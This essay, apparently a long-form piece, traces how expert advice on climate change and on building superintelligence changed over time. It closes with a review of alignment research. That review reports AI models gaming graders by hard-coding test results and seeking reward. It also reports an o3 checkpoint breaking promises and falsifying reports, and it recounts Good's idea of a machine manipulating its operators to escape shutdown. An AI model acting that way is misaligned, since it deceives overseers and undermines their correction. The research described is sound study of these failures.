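Their most alarming numbers concerned Antarctica. They supposed that the extra carbon dioxide would change the Earth's heat balance by 2%, and that half of the extra energy would go into melting Antarctic ice, which would then take 400 years to melt. They put the total sea-level rise from this melting at 400 feet, about twice the modern figure. If the ice took 1,000 years to melt, they wrote, the sea would rise by 40 feet (12 metres) per century. But no known process would concentrate half the planet's surplus heat on one continent. The IPCC's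 likely range for sea-level rise between about 2000 and 2100 is roughly 0.3 to 1 metre, depending on emissions.

Alongside these figures, the group listed effects that could be seen as benefits. Plants would grow faster where they had enough water and nutrients. Warmer water had already improved cod fishing around Greenland, and the group described the change in the North Atlantic as an "amelioration". In its conclusions, the group said only that the climatic changes "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings".

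### Reflecting particles instead of less fuel

Because the changes might be harmful, the group advised the government to explore ways of changing the climate in the opposite direction. One was to spread tiny, buoyant, reflective particles over large areas of ocean so that the Earth would reflect more sunlight. They estimated that enough particles to partly cover a square mile would cost perhaps $100, and that a 1% change in reflectivity might cost about $500 million a year. They wrote that such costs "do not seem excessive", given how much climate matters. The technology might also help prevent hurricanes, they said. They also wanted research into seeding high clouds.

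The two prices imply treating 5 million square miles a year, an area larger than the United States. The group did not estimate how the particles would affect marine life, or how sunlight and rainfall would change in different regions. Reflecting sunlight would at least tend to lower the average temperature. But carbon dioxide would keep building up, so governments would have to spread more and more particles for centuries, and the gas would warm the Earth quickly if they stopped.

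The panel's conclusions did not propose burning less fuel, and the American Institute of Physics says the panel did not consider it. Yet the panel's own table showed that holding fuel use at the 1959 level would halve the rise that 5% growth would cause. The panel forecast growth in fuel use but did not treat it as something governments could influence.

The wider report even contained a suitable policy, since the panel wanted special taxes on polluters in general (Climate Files, *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*). The appendix called carbon dioxide a pollutant, but neither its conclusions nor the main report's passage on climate linked these taxes to carbon dioxide.

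The advice had little effect. Officials mostly ignored the subject, although Hudson, in *60 years ago today* (2025), found extensive newspaper coverage, some of it far more alarming than the appendix. One reporter wrote that children "could choke in a world of stifling heat and violent storms". In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences saw no cause for dire warnings, though its experts wanted the carbon dioxide build-up monitored.

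### Would the world warm or cool?

In 1970, people who accepted the mechanism still disagreed about how serious the problem was. John Whitaker, an aide to President Nixon, called the human capacity to alter the climate a "particularly hairy" problem, according to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*. That year the climatologist Helmut Landsberg wrote that if carbon dioxide kept rising at the then-current rate, it might at worst cause 2 °C of warming over 400 years, which could "hardly be called cataclysmic".

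Landsberg's judgement was reasonable for the case he described, but he assumed, as Arrhenius and Callendar had, that emissions would not grow. The world has warmed by about 1 °C in the 55 years since.

The British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer made a much better forecast in 1972. He predicted 0.6 °C of warming by 2000, which the American Institute of Physics counts as correct, and saw "no immediate cause for alarm". He may have been right about the period up to 2000, but his forecast left out the later warming that emissions before then would cause.

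Other scientists expected the world to cool, and for a few years in the early 1970s many thought a new ice age was the greater risk. Northern temperatures had been falling since the 1940s, and smoke and sulphate particles from industry were visibly blocking sunlight. The British climate historian Hubert Lamb pointed out that carbon dioxide could not explain the large climate changes he had found in records since the Middle Ages.

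The dispute depended partly on how long particles and carbon dioxide stay in the air. Suppose that industry emits both in fixed proportion, at a rate *E* that grows by a fraction *r* each year. Particles fall out after a time *τ* of a week or two, so the amount in the air is about *Eτ*. Carbon dioxide accumulates, and after long growth the amount added is roughly proportional to *E/r*. While *r* stays constant, the two amounts therefore grow at about the same rate. Cooling from the particles could eventually exceed the warming, because each further addition of carbon dioxide warms the Earth less than the one before. But once emissions stop growing, the particles level off within weeks while carbon dioxide keeps rising.

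The fear of cooling was reasonable for anyone who expected smoky industry to grow without limit. Instead, rich countries passed clean-air laws, and global temperatures began to rise again in the 1970s.

Fear of a new ice age also led some technological optimists to suggest spreading soot over the Arctic snow from cargo aircraft, or shattering the ice with "clean" thermonuclear explosions. Either would have added to the warming that was about to resume.

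From about 1956, Soviet engineers discussed damming the Bering Strait and pumping Arctic water into the Pacific to draw warm Atlantic water north, melt the Arctic sea ice and warm Siberia. John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, thought the idea worth exploring with the Soviets. Budyko advised against it because nobody could predict the effects, although he had studied how dark dust might melt the ice. In theory, dust would have to clear the ice only once, because the dark water beneath would absorb enough sunlight to stop it re-forming.

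That permanence was also the strongest argument against trying to melt the Arctic sea ice. In 1971 a group of American experts warned that the melting might be hard to reverse if it had bad side effects. Lamb suggested waiting until scientists had a system for forecasting the natural climate that had worked for perhaps a hundred years. People could accept either objection even if they disagreed about whether an open Arctic would be good.

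### The Academy reports of 1977, 1979 and 1983

Official advice in the United States then changed direction more than once. In 1977, twelve years after the 1965 report, another panel under Revelle reported to the National Academy of Sciences. The study's *Overview and Recommendations* still listed countervailing action among four crucial questions, along with what a changed climate would mean for human societies. But the panel had little hope for large schemes such as planting huge forests to absorb carbon dioxide. The American Institute of Physics says the panel thought a turn to renewable energy was more practical.

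In 1979 the Academy asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to assess the physics. The group compared the leading computer models and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. They found no reason to think the effects would be negligible. The group was not asked to advise on fuel, but in the foreword the meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote that the slow warming of the oceans would delay visible changes, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

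In 1983 a larger Academy committee under the physicist William Nierenberg concluded that the evidence did not yet justify moving away from fossil fuels, and recommended more research. Its members included Revelle, Smagorinsky and the economists William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling. They nevertheless accepted Charney's range, expected carbon dioxide to double some time after the middle of the twenty-first century, and thought the sea might rise by about 70 cm in a century.

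So the two reports agreed on the mechanism and its strength and still pointed to different actions. Nierenberg's committee had a serious case:

- They expected to learn a lot in the following years and thought this would be worth more than the damage from a short delay.
- Their chapter on farming suggested that, for American crops, the direct benefit of extra carbon dioxide would roughly offset the harm from a warmer, drier climate.
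- Schelling stressed that people already live in very different climates and that richer societies adapt more easily.
- Cuts looked expensive and weak. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the same year that even a worldwide ban on coal by 2000 would delay 2 °C of warming by only about 15 years.

The case against waiting was based on delays in the climate system. In 1981 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Phil Jones estimated that the effects of carbon dioxide might not be detectable until about 2000. They argued that by then a change larger than any of the past century could be unavoidable, so governments might have to decide on cuts before scientists had proof. In 1982 Environment Canada's *Climate and Carbon Dioxide* told the public to expect "dramatic social, economic and political impacts" if concentrations kept growing.

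Later events supported Wigley and Jones. Research after 1983 mostly confirmed Charney's estimate, while people kept building power stations, cars and cities that ran on fossil fuel. Of all the carbon dioxide people have ever released from fossil fuels, they have released about two thirds since Nierenberg's committee reported. Waiting might have worked better if governments had agreed in advance what finding would make them act.

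### Does warming do more harm than good?

Evidence on this question is far better now than it was in 1983. In its latest full assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, the IPCC found that human activity had warmed the world by about 1.1 °C and that the sea had risen 20 cm since 1901. It concluded with high confidence that warming had already caused widespread losses to people and nature. Farm productivity has kept growing, but warming has slowed that growth, mainly in middle and low latitudes. The IPCC also judged that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in highly vulnerable places.

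Estimates of the total cost are much less certain. The IPCC found the economic studies so hard to compare that it declined to give a single range. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1 °C of global warming lowers world output by about 12%, several times more than most earlier studies found. Another prominent 2024 paper, in *Nature*, forecast a 19% loss of income by mid-century, but its authors withdrew it in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data from one country had distorted the result.

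The case that warming brings benefits is strongest for the first degree or so. A 2021 study led by Monash University attributed about 5 million deaths a year to unsuitable temperatures, and roughly nine in ten of those deaths were linked to cold. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of deaths linked to cold fell by more than the share linked to heat rose. Satellite images also show that much of the world's vegetation has become greener, largely because of the extra carbon dioxide.

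Suppose these gains really did outweigh the losses at first. If the net benefit of warming by *T* degrees is

**G = aT − bT²**

then *G* stays positive until *T* reaches *a/b*, but it starts to fall at half that temperature. In a 2009 survey of economic estimates, Richard Tol fitted a curve of this form that showed a net gain up to about 2.2 °C. On that curve each further bit of warming does harm beyond 1.1 °C, and the world is now at about 1.4 °C. Someone who accepted Tol's curve would think that warming had been good so far and should still advise stopping it. Tol later corrected errors in the survey, and only one of its estimates still showed a large gain.

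Totals also don't show that most of the benefits go to cold countries, many of them rich, and most of the harm to hot, poor ones. The evidence strongly supports the judgement that further warming is harmful on balance, though economists still disagree widely about how much it will cost.

### How long the advice took

In 1988, 92 years after Arrhenius's paper, a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. That year's hot summer also brought the subject to wide public attention in the United States, as the American Institute of Physics recounts. By the first decade of this century, nearly all major national science academies and scientific societies were recommending strict limits on greenhouse gas emissions.

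General agreement that governments should cut emissions therefore came a little more than a century after Arrhenius identified the mechanism. For about sixty of those years, most scientists thought the mechanism did not work or did not matter. After Plass's calculation, it took nearly fifty more years to reach that agreement.

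## Early AI risk analyses that called for building the machine sooner

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the Earth, and urged people to destroy them all. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good also expected machines to far surpass human intelligence, but he argued for building one soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

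Arrhenius welcomed warming but did not ask anyone to cause it. Good called for building a superintelligent machine sooner, as did the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the late 1990s. Both later came to think that doing so could destroy humanity.

### Good's argument

During the Second World War, Good worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers used some of the first electronic computers against German ciphers. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He concluded that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine, and much of his 1965 paper is about how the brain might represent meaning. His argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph:

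1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is then the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

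Good also answered the British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when people could make human brains by having children. Good thought that if anyone could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent.

The weak step is the fourth. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by an amount *g*, and each later improvement is *r* times the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total improvement never exceeds

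**g / (1 − r)**

If *r* is 0.5, all later generations together add only as much as the first improvement. Intelligence grows without limit only if *r* is at least 1.

The same series describes the feedbacks that amplify warming. They raise the effect of doubled carbon dioxide from about 1.2 °C to about 3 °C, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.6. This feedback is strong, but the total warming it produces is finite. Good gave no reason to think that machine design would behave differently, so his "unquestionably" was too strong. Yudkowsky later analysed the argument in terms of the returns from reinvesting intelligence in better intelligence, and he treated the size of those returns as an open problem.

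Good was right to bet on neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems, but wrong about the timing. He thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

### The docility condition

The same page quotes Good's sentence about the last invention but cuts it off before the condition that the machine be docile. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that people almost always leave out this condition. He points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good was counting on the machine itself to explain how to control it.

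This looks circular, because people would have to control the machine well enough to get honest advice from it before they had its advice on how to control it. If it were not docile, they should not trust that advice.

Good understood the problem by 1959, when he wrote that an intelligence explosion could lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" (quoted in lukeprog's 2012 timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained that people could not rely on switching the machine off, because it might recommend its own operators, choosing older men who did not fear for their jobs and making sure they were well paid. Later it could replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

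In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that within a few years of their own time, the readers could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

Good's condition still has some merit. It requires less than permanent control, because the first machine only has to be honest for long enough to help. People might also be able to check its advice, as mathematicians can often check a proof they could not have found. But they would have to recognise bad advice from a machine cleverer than they were, on a subject they did not yet understand.

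### Why he wanted it early

Good did not explain why the machine had to come soon. Barrat thinks Good had seen computers help defeat one mortal threat and hoped they would deal with the next, which in the 1960s was nuclear war. The dates partly support Barrat. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, which reproduces Good's acknowledgements, the paper grew out of a talk in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. Barrat also lists President Kennedy's assassination, but Good had finished his first draft seven months earlier.

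A simple model shows what the advice depends on. Suppose people run a risk *h* each year of destroying themselves in some other way, and that the machine would end that risk. The machine itself destroys them with probability *q* if they build it now, or *q′* if they use another year to prepare. Waiting a year is better if

**(1 − h)(1 − q′) > 1 − q**

If *h* is 1% and *q* is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if that year's work lowers the danger from the machine by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks nuclear war is likely, or that nobody can learn to control such a machine before it exists, should want it built early. Good may have believed both. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of making it ethical.

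The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a fuller argument for haste in 1988. He accepted that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought people had little choice but to rush ahead, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the swelling Sun would threaten us sooner or later anyway. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from how long humans have survived that *h* for natural hazards like these is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from the machine by 0.006 percentage points, so these hazards gave Moravec a reason to build the machine eventually, but not to hurry.

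### From survival to extinction

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. He recalled his opening sentence about survival, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

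Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of it after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for almost thirty years, who gave him a copy. The source is therefore a single unpublished document that Barrat made public in a book arguing that superintelligence is likely to end badly. Barrat is also careless with some details, such as placing Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8.

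The quotation is still probably genuine, since Pendleton handled Good's papers, the award is on record, and the worry fits what Good had published in 1959 and 1970. It is weaker evidence of how firmly he held the view, because the tone is playful, he only "suspects", and he gives one reason in one sentence. Virginia Tech reissued the opening of the 1965 paper in 2005 with "survival" unchanged, but this is weak evidence that he hadn't changed his mind, since reprints normally keep the original words.

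The reason he gave was also an old one. In 1966, a year after Good's paper, a writer named Cade argued that any nation with such a machine would want to use it to the full. Limiting the information it received would make its advice worse, but removing the limits would give it control of the country. Other nations would then have to do the same or submit to those that had. Good could have weighed this argument decades earlier. If it is right, it undermines his original advice, because starting early helps little if any nation that stops to make its machine docile loses out to its rivals.

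### Yudkowsky's plan and his change of mind

Yudkowsky was 17 when he published *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), an essay that called for building superintelligence as soon as possible. He pointed to disease, hunger and torture, and to about 150,000 deaths a day. If a superintelligence could end all this, every day of delay meant a great deal of preventable suffering and death.

He opened by calculating what would happen if AIs as capable as humans took over the research that was doubling computing speed about every two years. They would take two years to double their own speed. At twice the speed, they would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed would become infinite within four years. This calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. If each doubling also takes six months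 of building factories or waiting for experiments, no doubling can take less than six months, and growth is only exponential.

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 and preferred 2005. He wanted a self-improving AI to arrive before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. Good had made the same argument about a different danger. That year Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013, to build such an AI.

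In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of 2008 essays explaining what had gone wrong, Yudkowsky reconstructed an argument he had made in about 1997. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored in deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it, and a superintelligence is the best hope of finding it. Anyone who objected that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity was either admitting that wiping out humanity was right or saying that nothing was right, in which case building it could not be wrong.

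The argument leaves out the possibility that wiping out humanity would be terrible and the machine would do it anyway. Yudkowsky had assumed that a mind clever enough to discover what was right would also act on it. He had some excuse, because many philosophers have held that seeing a moral truth clearly is enough to move a rational being, and nobody has refuted them outright. But the theory was disputed, and he risked a great deal by relying on it.

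He also described how he had grown so confident. When he presented his plan on an internet mailing list in the 1990s, people objected that morality was arbitrary, or that everyone looks after themselves and a superintelligence would too. He refuted these objections, which he thought were poor, and took that as a sign that he was right. A reader who checked and rejected the Alabama newspaper's story about a boiling Earth could have made the same mistake about carbon dioxide.

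Around 2000 Yudkowsky began to work on how to give an AI moral goals. Over the next few years he came to see intelligence as the power to steer the world towards a target, whatever the target is, and concluded that his original project could have destroyed the world if it had succeeded. His institute later changed its purpose, which Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

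Yudkowsky's reversal is much better documented than Good's because he published both the early essays and the retraction, with his reasons. The 2008 essays, though, depend partly on his memory of what he thought a decade earlier.

### Where the reasoning broke

Yudkowsky's main error was to assume that intelligence brings good goals. This made his judgment of how good superintelligence would be unreliable, since he had in effect left that judgment to the machine and agreed in advance to approve of whatever it chose. He may well have been right that more research would bring superintelligence sooner. If so, his mistake about goals was enough to make him recommend the opposite of what his good intentions called for.

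Good had never made that assumption. He wrote about extermination in 1959, and his docility condition makes sense only if a clever machine might not be docile. He still wanted people to survive in 1998, as he had in 1965, but he came to doubt that building the machine sooner was the way to achieve this. He had expected an early machine to help people survive, and later thought that competition would prevent them from keeping control of it.

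Good and Yudkowsky both stopped favouring haste while still believing in an intelligence explosion, so more work on whether machines can improve themselves would not have corrected either mistake. Two reversals are not much evidence about how often such advice is wrong, especially since a search for reversals leaves out people who went on favouring haste.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, saw the problem of giving machines the right goals early and did not call for haste. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed a program that had learned to beat its programmer at draughts. He warned that machines might act too fast for people to notice a mistake in time to interfere. He therefore argued that people should be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine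 is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener often illustrated this with *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive exactly that sum, as compensation for their son's death.

His predictions about jobs were much less accurate. He expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression unless society took countermeasures. In its 2013 study, MIRI judged these concerns naive and thought that better reasoning habits would have produced better predictions even at the time, though it added that the unemployment might still come. American unemployment, which had reached about 25% in 1933, never passed 11% in the half century after Wiener died in 1964. His forecast is harder to score because it was conditional on countermeasures, but nothing governments did about automation in those years seems large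 enough to explain so wide a miss.

Wiener was badly wrong about the economic effects of machines but perceptive about how they could end up pursuing the wrong purposes. A critic who dismissed the second warning because the first was wrong would have missed the more valuable part of his work.

His advice was also safer than Good's. Checking a machine's purpose before starting something one cannot stop is a *robust action*, meaning one that does acceptably well under many assumptions about the future. If the machine is harmless, the check wastes some time. The advice is harder to follow in a race like the one Cade described, where the developer who skips the check finishes first.

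### Is an intelligence explosion under way?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI would improve itself. Yudkowsky thought a single project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and spread between competitors, as they do in the rest of the economy. Companies now use AI heavily in AI research, so there is some direct evidence on their disagreement.

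*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

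Automating much of the coding can leave overall progress nearly unchanged. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by a factor of

**1 / (1 − s + s/k)**

If coding were 30% of the work and AI made it ten times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.43, because researchers would still have to decide what to try and wait for the results.

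AI is getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

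Another year at that pace would multiply efficiency by 16. Arrhenius and Callendar wrongly assumed that a growing quantity would stay constant, but expecting rapid growth to last can also be a mistake. The series covers less than a year, and efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has a ceiling because each conclusion requires at least one experiment. The result matters because it concerns a part of research that faster coding does not improve.

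In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). That is a more positive assessment than the one in the October report. The two may be compatible, because AI's help could be what keeps progress steady if each advance is harder than the last. The situation may also have changed since the company took its measurements. For now, the October figures deserve more weight, because they describe measured progress and a company's executives have commercial reasons to stress how well its AI works.

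AI already helps people design better AI, which supports the third step of Good's argument. The fourth step does not yet have support, because nobody has shown that each improvement makes the next one large or quick enough for an intelligence explosion. No existing system meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

Nobody yet knows whether it was wrong to advise building an ultraintelligent machine early. Scientists have measured the effects of the first degree of warming, so they can say that Arrhenius was wrong to welcome several. No one has seen what an ultraintelligent machine does, or compared the results of building one early with those of building one late. People have so far survived the nuclear danger without such a machine, though that does not prove the danger was small. But Good came to suspect, and Yudkowsky to believe, that the machine each had wanted to hurry could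 cause human extinction.

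## The present alignment argument and its main objections

Good and Yudkowsky reasoned about machines that nobody had built. Alignment researchers now apply a similar argument to current AI systems and to the more capable ones they expect to follow, and they can test some of it by experiment.

### The argument in four premises

1. Developers train AI systems on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want.
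2. A system may learn to pursue the proxy, or another goal that happened to score well, instead of what its developers intended.
3. The more able a system is, the harder it becomes for people to notice such a goal and correct it.
4. A very able system with an uncorrected goal of this kind could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Developers train on proxies | Plain from how companies train their systems |
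| Systems may learn an unintended goal | Experiments support it, though not in every model |
| Ability makes correction harder | Some indirect support from experiments, and some evidence against |
| The result could be catastrophic | Reasoning only |

Proxies enter mainly through reinforcement learning. A system attempts many tasks, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer may want software that works, but the grader checks only whether it passes certain tests. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely exploit such gaps, for example by writing the expected test results straight into their code.

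Nobody can safely test whether the result would be catastrophic. The usual reasoning is that a machine pursuing a high score does best if it controls the scoring. It would then do worse if it let people take that control back, just as MIRI's cauldron-filling machine does worse if people switch it off. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes its own analysis of how people might lose control as inherently speculative.

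The weak point in Arrhenius's thinking was his judgement of whether the outcome would be good or bad, which hardly anyone disputes in the case of AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the opinions of guests on a popular technology podcast into separate premises. Of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions it compared about existential risk from AI, 82% contradicted each other. The two sides differed mainly over causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people can manage the risk, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and the language models had to infer many value judgements that speakers left unstated. Still, the result suggests the AI dispute is mostly about whether the mechanism works, how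 strongly and how fast.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards

A system can pick up habits that its grader never looks for. Suppose that researchers can score every answer a model gives for some trait, such as agreeing with the user. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight *w*. If *s* is the trait score of an answer, the average level *T* of the trait changes by

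**ΔT = Cov(w, s)**

The covariance on the right is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. For example, a model might agree with the user in half its answers. If one step makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward agreement itself, as long as agreeing answers tend to score well.

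Biologists know a fuller version of this formula as the Price equation, which describes how traits spread under natural selection. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived it for AI training and tested it on a small language model. They gave the model arithmetic questions with four possible answers and told it which answer another person had suggested. The grader rewarded correct answers and ignored the suggestions. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. After 100 training steps, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test.

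Following a suggestion that is right half the time works better than guessing among four answers, so the habit helped the model during training. It then persisted where it no longer helped. The experiment shows that training with an accurate grader can produce an unintended habit, but the model was tiny and anyone could have spotted the habit.

A trait that earns reward in nearly every task would be more worrying. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research studied which pressures make traits more common. Their framework predicts that spreading the same amount of training over more varied tasks favours strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

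Training on more kinds of task favors reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader wants, over tricks specific to each task. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts. If they are spread over ten kinds of task, it gets 100 chances to learn each task's tricks. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only one chance to learn each task's tricks, but it can practice reward-seeking in all 1,000 attempts. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result, and with enough variety, reward-seeking comes to dominate even when it is very rare at the start. Developers cannot easily avoid this pressure because variety also makes systems more generally useful.

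### Do models side with their grader?

Reward-seeking means acting on what one expects the grader to reward. It is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version the grader preferred coding style A and users preferred style B. In the other, the preferences were the other way round. They then measured

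**grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when users prefer A)**

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. If the documents had covered only the grader, a shift towards its preferred style would have been weak evidence of this, since the model might have inferred that users wanted that style too.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of a run that trained it for ability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed little.

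The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. This time the documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as disagreeing, with one wanting the task finished and the other wanting honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference |
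|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to deceive. The other figure is more informative because the model nearly always kept its word once it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. It did so because of the grader, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify official reports, gave a similar pattern.

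To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other tests, it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because that training had not fully worked. They also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

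The main result is less uniform than the averages suggest, because the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four principal coding tests. The copies had also received no safety training, so we cannot infer from them how the released o3 would behave. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, but it matters because outsiders can check it. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the tendency may depend on details of OpenAI's training. Reward-seeking can therefore grow during training, but nobody has shown that it necessarily does.

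Developers also see unintended behaviour outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report of unintended actions Claude took during evaluations and the company's own use.

### "Developers can correct these systems"

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued for optimism in the essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argued that people have far more power over an AI system than over a child, an employee or an animal. Developers can inspect and change every number inside it, run it through any situation as often as they like, and adjust its behaviour directly through training. Parents have none of these tools, yet most children grow up to share many of their values.

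Recent experiments support this view. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, among them deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents worked on small models with two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Groups of five agents read the literature, proposed methods and trained a model for about half an hour per attempt, for up to 48 hours. On each test, their score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

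**share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)**

Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. This stopped the agents from succeeding by fixing only the easiest test.

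For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved results on a further test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues had proposals from 28 experienced researchers, and the best AI method beat the best human one every time. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Even if all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average.

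OpenAI has had success with a broader method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but devoted 5% of one model's training to conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Even when the conversations were all about health, the model cheated less on coding tasks.

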